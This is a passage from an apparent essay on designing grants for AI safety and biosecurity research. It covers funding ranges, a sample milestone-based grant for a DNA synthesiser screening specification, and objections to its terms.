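| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | 6 to 24 months for a single project |
| Open Philanthropy, planning grants for moonshots | not specified | 3 or 6 months |
| Alignment Project, first round | £50,000 to £1 million | 6 to 24 months recommended |
| CIFAR, Canadian projects | C$165,000 a year | 1 year, possibly 2 |
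| Cooperative AI Foundation, Conitzer's laboratory | $500,000 | 2021 to 2025 |

Very small grants occasionally lead to very large ones. Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets to make grants, provided $143,000 in 2023 to start the research organisation Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (Manifund, *Regranting in 2026*, 2026). Manifund chose this example while raising money, and it doesn't show how often small grants attract follow-on funding or what the research achieved. EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund mostly makes early-stage grants below $150,000, and EA Funds expects most of them to return little or nothing.

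### A sample grant

A one-year, $500,000 grant for the three researchers to write the DNA synthesiser specification could have these terms, with illustrative figures:

1. The team starts with the hardest question, which is whether any written specification can match specialists' judgement of which sequences are dangerous. It has four months and $170,000 to find out.
2. Biologists who did not help write the specification choose 500 test cases, and two separate panels judge them. The grant ends if the panels disagree with each other on more than 10 per cent of the cases. It also ends if the specification, after one revision, still allows more than 1 per cent of the sequences that both panels reject.
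3. The funder reviews the design in month ten, before its board allocates large grants. The review moves forward if outside evaluators find that AI progress has doubled in speed again, or if an AI company begins to rely on AI researchers alone.
4. The team records every definition it rejects and the case that defeated it, and keeps its code and tests in a form that other people or AI systems can run.
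5. A biosecurity specialist reads each result before publication, and the dangerous test cases stay in restricted storage.
6. Someone who did not choose the grant decides on follow-on funding. If the grant ends early, the researchers receive two months' pay.

At the review, the funder estimates *q* and the chance that the design works, then multiplies them. Follow-on funding is worthwhile only if the product is above the original threshold of 12.5 per cent. A design with a 40 per cent chance of working qualifies if *q* is 0.35, but not if it is 0.3.

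### Objections to the terms

Starting with the hardest question can lead a funder to drop a good idea too early. A team may need a year of easier work to develop the tools for that question, so an honest failure in month four would be weak evidence against the idea. The funder should therefore ask how the team plans to answer the question before agreeing to the date. If the team has no method yet, a three-month planning grant makes more sense than a test it is bound to fail.

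A broader objection to the second term is that fixed milestones distort basic research. Researchers who must promise results may choose problems they already know how to solve, or stick to a plan after discovering something better. Neuronpedia, another Manifund grantee, began with $2,500 and an idea for a game, and later became a set of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. If a funder had insisted on the game, those tools might not have been built.

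Payment rules can make the distortion worse. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after teams report on their milestones, and reviews the final report to see whether the team achieved all the agreed outcomes (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). This protects public money, but a researcher whose salary depends on the next milestone has a strong reason to choose one they are likely to reach.

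The sample grant is meant to avoid this by fixing very little. It sets one test of the central claim, leaves the daily work to the team and pays salaries in advance. Outsiders choose the test cases so that the team cannot pick easy ones. If the team finds a better question, it should be able to propose a new test once, in writing, before it sees the result of the old one. None of this would suit agent foundations, where a funder should probably judge the people and fund them for several years, as the Cooperative AI Foundation did.

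Linking the review to timelines could make the funder overreact to news. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply between August and November, and it could reverse part of that change within another month. The funder should therefore use an early review only to decide whether to plan for follow-on funding. A team that passes the month-four test should be able to finish the year, because the last few months cost little and may produce most of the usable records.

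Keeping good records takes time away from research, and much of what a team learns is hard to write down. The funder could set aside $25,000 for record-keeping and test the records by asking an outside researcher and a current AI model to reproduce one finding using only the records. For the DNA synthesiser, this term also conflicts with the fifth. The cases where earlier definitions failed are the most useful ones for whoever continues the work, but some of them would be just as useful to an attacker. The funder would have to decide in advance who may see these cases, and accept that fewer people could then check the work.

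An independent decision-maker will usually understand the design less well than the grantmaker who chose it. Paying two specialists to advise the decision-maker would help, provided neither hopes to work on the next stage. Paying researchers for two months after an early stop would give them less reason to hide a bad result in month four. This may look like a reward for failure, and it costs about $60,000 if their salaries total $360,000 a year.

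All this would be far too much for a $25,000 grant, because the panels alone could cost more than the research. One clear question, a date and a few pages of notes are probably enough for a grant that size, and the funder should expect to learn less.
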